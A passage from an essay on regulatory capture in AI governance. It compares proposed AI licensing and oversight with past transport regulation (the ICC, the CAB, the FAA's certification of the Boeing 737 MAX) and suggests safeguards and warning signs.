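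Metcalf warns about what regulation could become, while the interviewed experts describe what they saw before it existed, so both could be right. A single rule can even be both weak and protective of large companies against competitors. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices. They would then have to do nothing new, while their competitors would have to catch up. Yew and Judge (2025) similarly argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' safety techniques also help them influence the law.

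### Expensive models and cheap substitutes

Trucking certificates were valuable because almost anyone with a truck could otherwise have competed. Very few companies can afford to build a frontier model, so requiring a licence would often exclude nobody who could otherwise have entered. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

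Railroads are a better comparison on this point. A small town's only railroad rarely needed the ICC to keep out a second one, because building a line was expensive, but it did want protection from trucks, a cheaper substitute. The AI equivalent of trucks is a model that matches last year's frontier at much lower cost. Ball estimates that the cost of a given capability falls about tenfold within a year. Established companies are therefore likely to press harder for restrictions on cheap, downloadable or foreign models than for limits on new frontier laboratories. Some of those restrictions may be justified, as trucks did need safety rules.

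Falling costs also make it hard to write a threshold that works for long. A law that covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation will eventually reach small companies. SB 1047 would have had the opposite problem because it covered only models that exceeded a computation threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. One projection cited in *Boiler Wrecks* put the cost of training at the computation threshold at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029, so equally powerful models would have escaped the law as they became cheaper to train.

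High fixed costs might also revive the argument that companies need protection from destructive price wars. But Breen's conditions for lasting losses included a long-term fall in demand, and AI companies would struggle to show one.

### How Boeing influenced its safety regulator

The FAA's failure over the Boeing 737 MAX shows how capture can work at an agency concerned with safety.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, relying partly on Boeing employees whom it had authorised to check their own company's work. The aircraft had software called MCAS that automatically pushed its nose down in certain conditions, and most pilots did not know MCAS existed. MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people in total.

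*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the plane's two crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on poor oversight that it attributes to "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA". The committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), cites evidence that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf did not always tell it about possible safety problems. It also cites cases, documented by FAA officials, in which the agency's managers overruled its own experts at Boeing's request.

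Those requests connect the company's actions to the agency's decisions, which is the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. But Boeing also hid information, and an agency can be deceived without being captured. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Federal guidelines assumed four seconds, and Boeing withheld the result from the FAA.

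The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in a 2021 audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* also quotes the audit as saying that Boeing's procedures "do not ensure" that its authorised employees "are adequately independent". The audit supports the committee's criticism of delegation, though not necessarily its broader charge of capture.

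Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus aircraft. Competition was the remedy for the CAB's high fares, but here it increased the pressure to cut corners, and passengers could not detect the problem by comparing prices. AI companies know more about their models than officials do, and they are also racing each other. If an AI agency let developers' own staff carry out its tests, it could repeat the FAA's mistake even if every company followed the rules.

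### Competing private regulators or a public agency

Ball would avoid a central regulator because he thinks it would defer to companies that understood the technology better than it did. Congress might also underfund it, as he says happened to the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips.

Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set standards and audit developers each year. Developers could join one of these bodies or stay out. Those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

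Developers might all choose the most lenient body, so Ball adds a collective penalty. If two companies choose the same lax body and one company's model causes serious harm, the commission could revoke the body's licence, and both companies would lose their legal protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a body that is too lenient with the other.

The plan avoids most of the conditions that protected carriers, since a new developer would not need permission to start. However, the threat to revoke a private body's licence may not be credible. If that body had certified most of the large developers, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. The commission might hesitate, just as the CAB was reluctant to let weak airlines fail. The private bodies would also have a reason to lobby against licensing more of their competitors.

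Ball based the plan on "regulatory markets", an idea from law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield discusses both these markets and a register of frontier models. Officials could use a register to learn which models exist without having the power to decide who may build one.

The case for a public agency rests on access, expertise and enforcement. *Boiler Wrecks* argues from early laws on steamboats, food and cars that regulation of a new technology works only with technical expertise, central oversight and adaptable rules. It also notes that OpenAI's testing before GPT-4's release missed several of the model's abilities. A few historical cases can't prove that only a central agency would work, but the 737 MAX supports the point about expertise. Ball concedes that the American and British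 governments' AI safety institutes managed to hire capable experts.

A public agency can also threaten the companies it regulates, which *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes as the inverse of capture. The informal controls of 2026 made this a practical concern. Private bodies would somewhat limit the President's influence over a company's release plans, but not by much if the President could replace the commission that licensed those bodies.

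*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that rules for a particular technology entrench established companies, and that governments should mostly rely on existing law instead. Courts can handle many ordinary harms this way, but they usually act after the damage, and Ball objects that judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first standards. For rare and severe harms, a public agency with its own testers and the power to demand access would be better, with private auditors competing for routine work.

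### Which safeguards would help

The Council on Foreign Relations wants independent funding for standard-writing. This would help most with a standards body, because companies could not threaten to withdraw support over a strict test. But taxpayers funded the ICC and the CAB, and both still protected established carriers. Independent funding removes one source of pressure on an agency but does not change its legal powers.

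In-house expertise matters more for AI safety than it did for fares. An agency that cannot run its own tests has to trust the developer, as the FAA trusted Boeing. Good staff will also attract offers from the companies they regulate. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the movement of staff between government and the AI industry could reach the scale seen in defence. Requiring officials to wait before joining an AI company would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but could make recruitment harder.

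The transport record most strongly supports denying established companies a veto. Competitors should be able to submit evidence that a model is dangerous, but their lost revenue should not count against the model, and an objection alone should not delay a decision. An AI agency could also have a deadline for decisions, as the CAB did for air cargo, though it would need more time when a test revealed a serious problem. But Congress should not put the burden of proof on opponents, as the 1978 airline law did. Because AI safety rules protect third parties, the developer should have to show that its model meets them.

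Expiry dates have worked well against controls that protect companies from competition, as with the CAB's closure. An expiry date on a safety rule can help the companies it regulates, because they need only block its renewal. Congress should therefore put expiry dates on licensing powers and speed limits, and make inspections and incident reporting permanent. Fixed technical thresholds should also expire, because falling costs will change which companies they cover.

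### Measurable warning signs

An agency should publish how many new developers apply, how many withdraw and how long each decision takes. The approval rate alone can mislead, as the ICC's did, because it doesn't show how narrow the approvals are or how many firms never apply. It is more useful to compare newcomers with established companies whose models had similar test results. If newcomers wait 90 days and established companies wait 30, the agency should have to explain the difference. An established company's long safety record may justify the shorter wait, but that justification should weaken as newcomers build their own records.

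The price of licensed companies would be another clue. Suppose two AI start-ups have similar staff, computers and models, but only one has a licence. If buyers offer $500 million for it and $300 million for the other, the licence may be worth about $200 million. Real companies are rarely so similar, and a buyer may pay extra for talented researchers, so share prices are a better test where the companies are publicly traded. If licensed companies' shares fall when the agency announces easier entry, investors probably think the old rules protected profits, as trucking investors did when that industry was about to open up.

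Unlicensed and foreign models could be compared with licensed ones, as PSA and Southwest were compared with regulated airlines. Independent testers should measure the price, capability and safety of both. If unlicensed models repeatedly match licensed ones on safety but cost much less, the licence is probably restricting competition without much benefit. If they cause serious incidents more often, customers of licensed models may be paying for real protection. Foreign subsidies could distort the prices, and disasters may be too rare for incident counts to show a difference in safety.

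None of these measures would detect a regulator that was merely too lenient. To detect leniency, the agency should record how often licensed models fail its tests, how often outside testers find dangers the developer missed, and every time managers overrule technical staff. It should start keeping these records before licensing begins, because there may be few comparable unlicensed models afterwards.
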